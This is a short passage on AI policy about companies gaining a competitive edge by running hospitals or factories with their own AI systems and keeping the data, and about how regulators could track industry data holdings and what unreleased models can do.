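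A company could also pull ahead by running hospitals or factories with its own AIs and keeping what they learned. Its rivals could not get that knowledge by reading papers or hiring a few researchers. Regulators could watch for this by asking who holds the data from each industry and on what terms AI companies may use it. They would also need to know what unreleased models can do.
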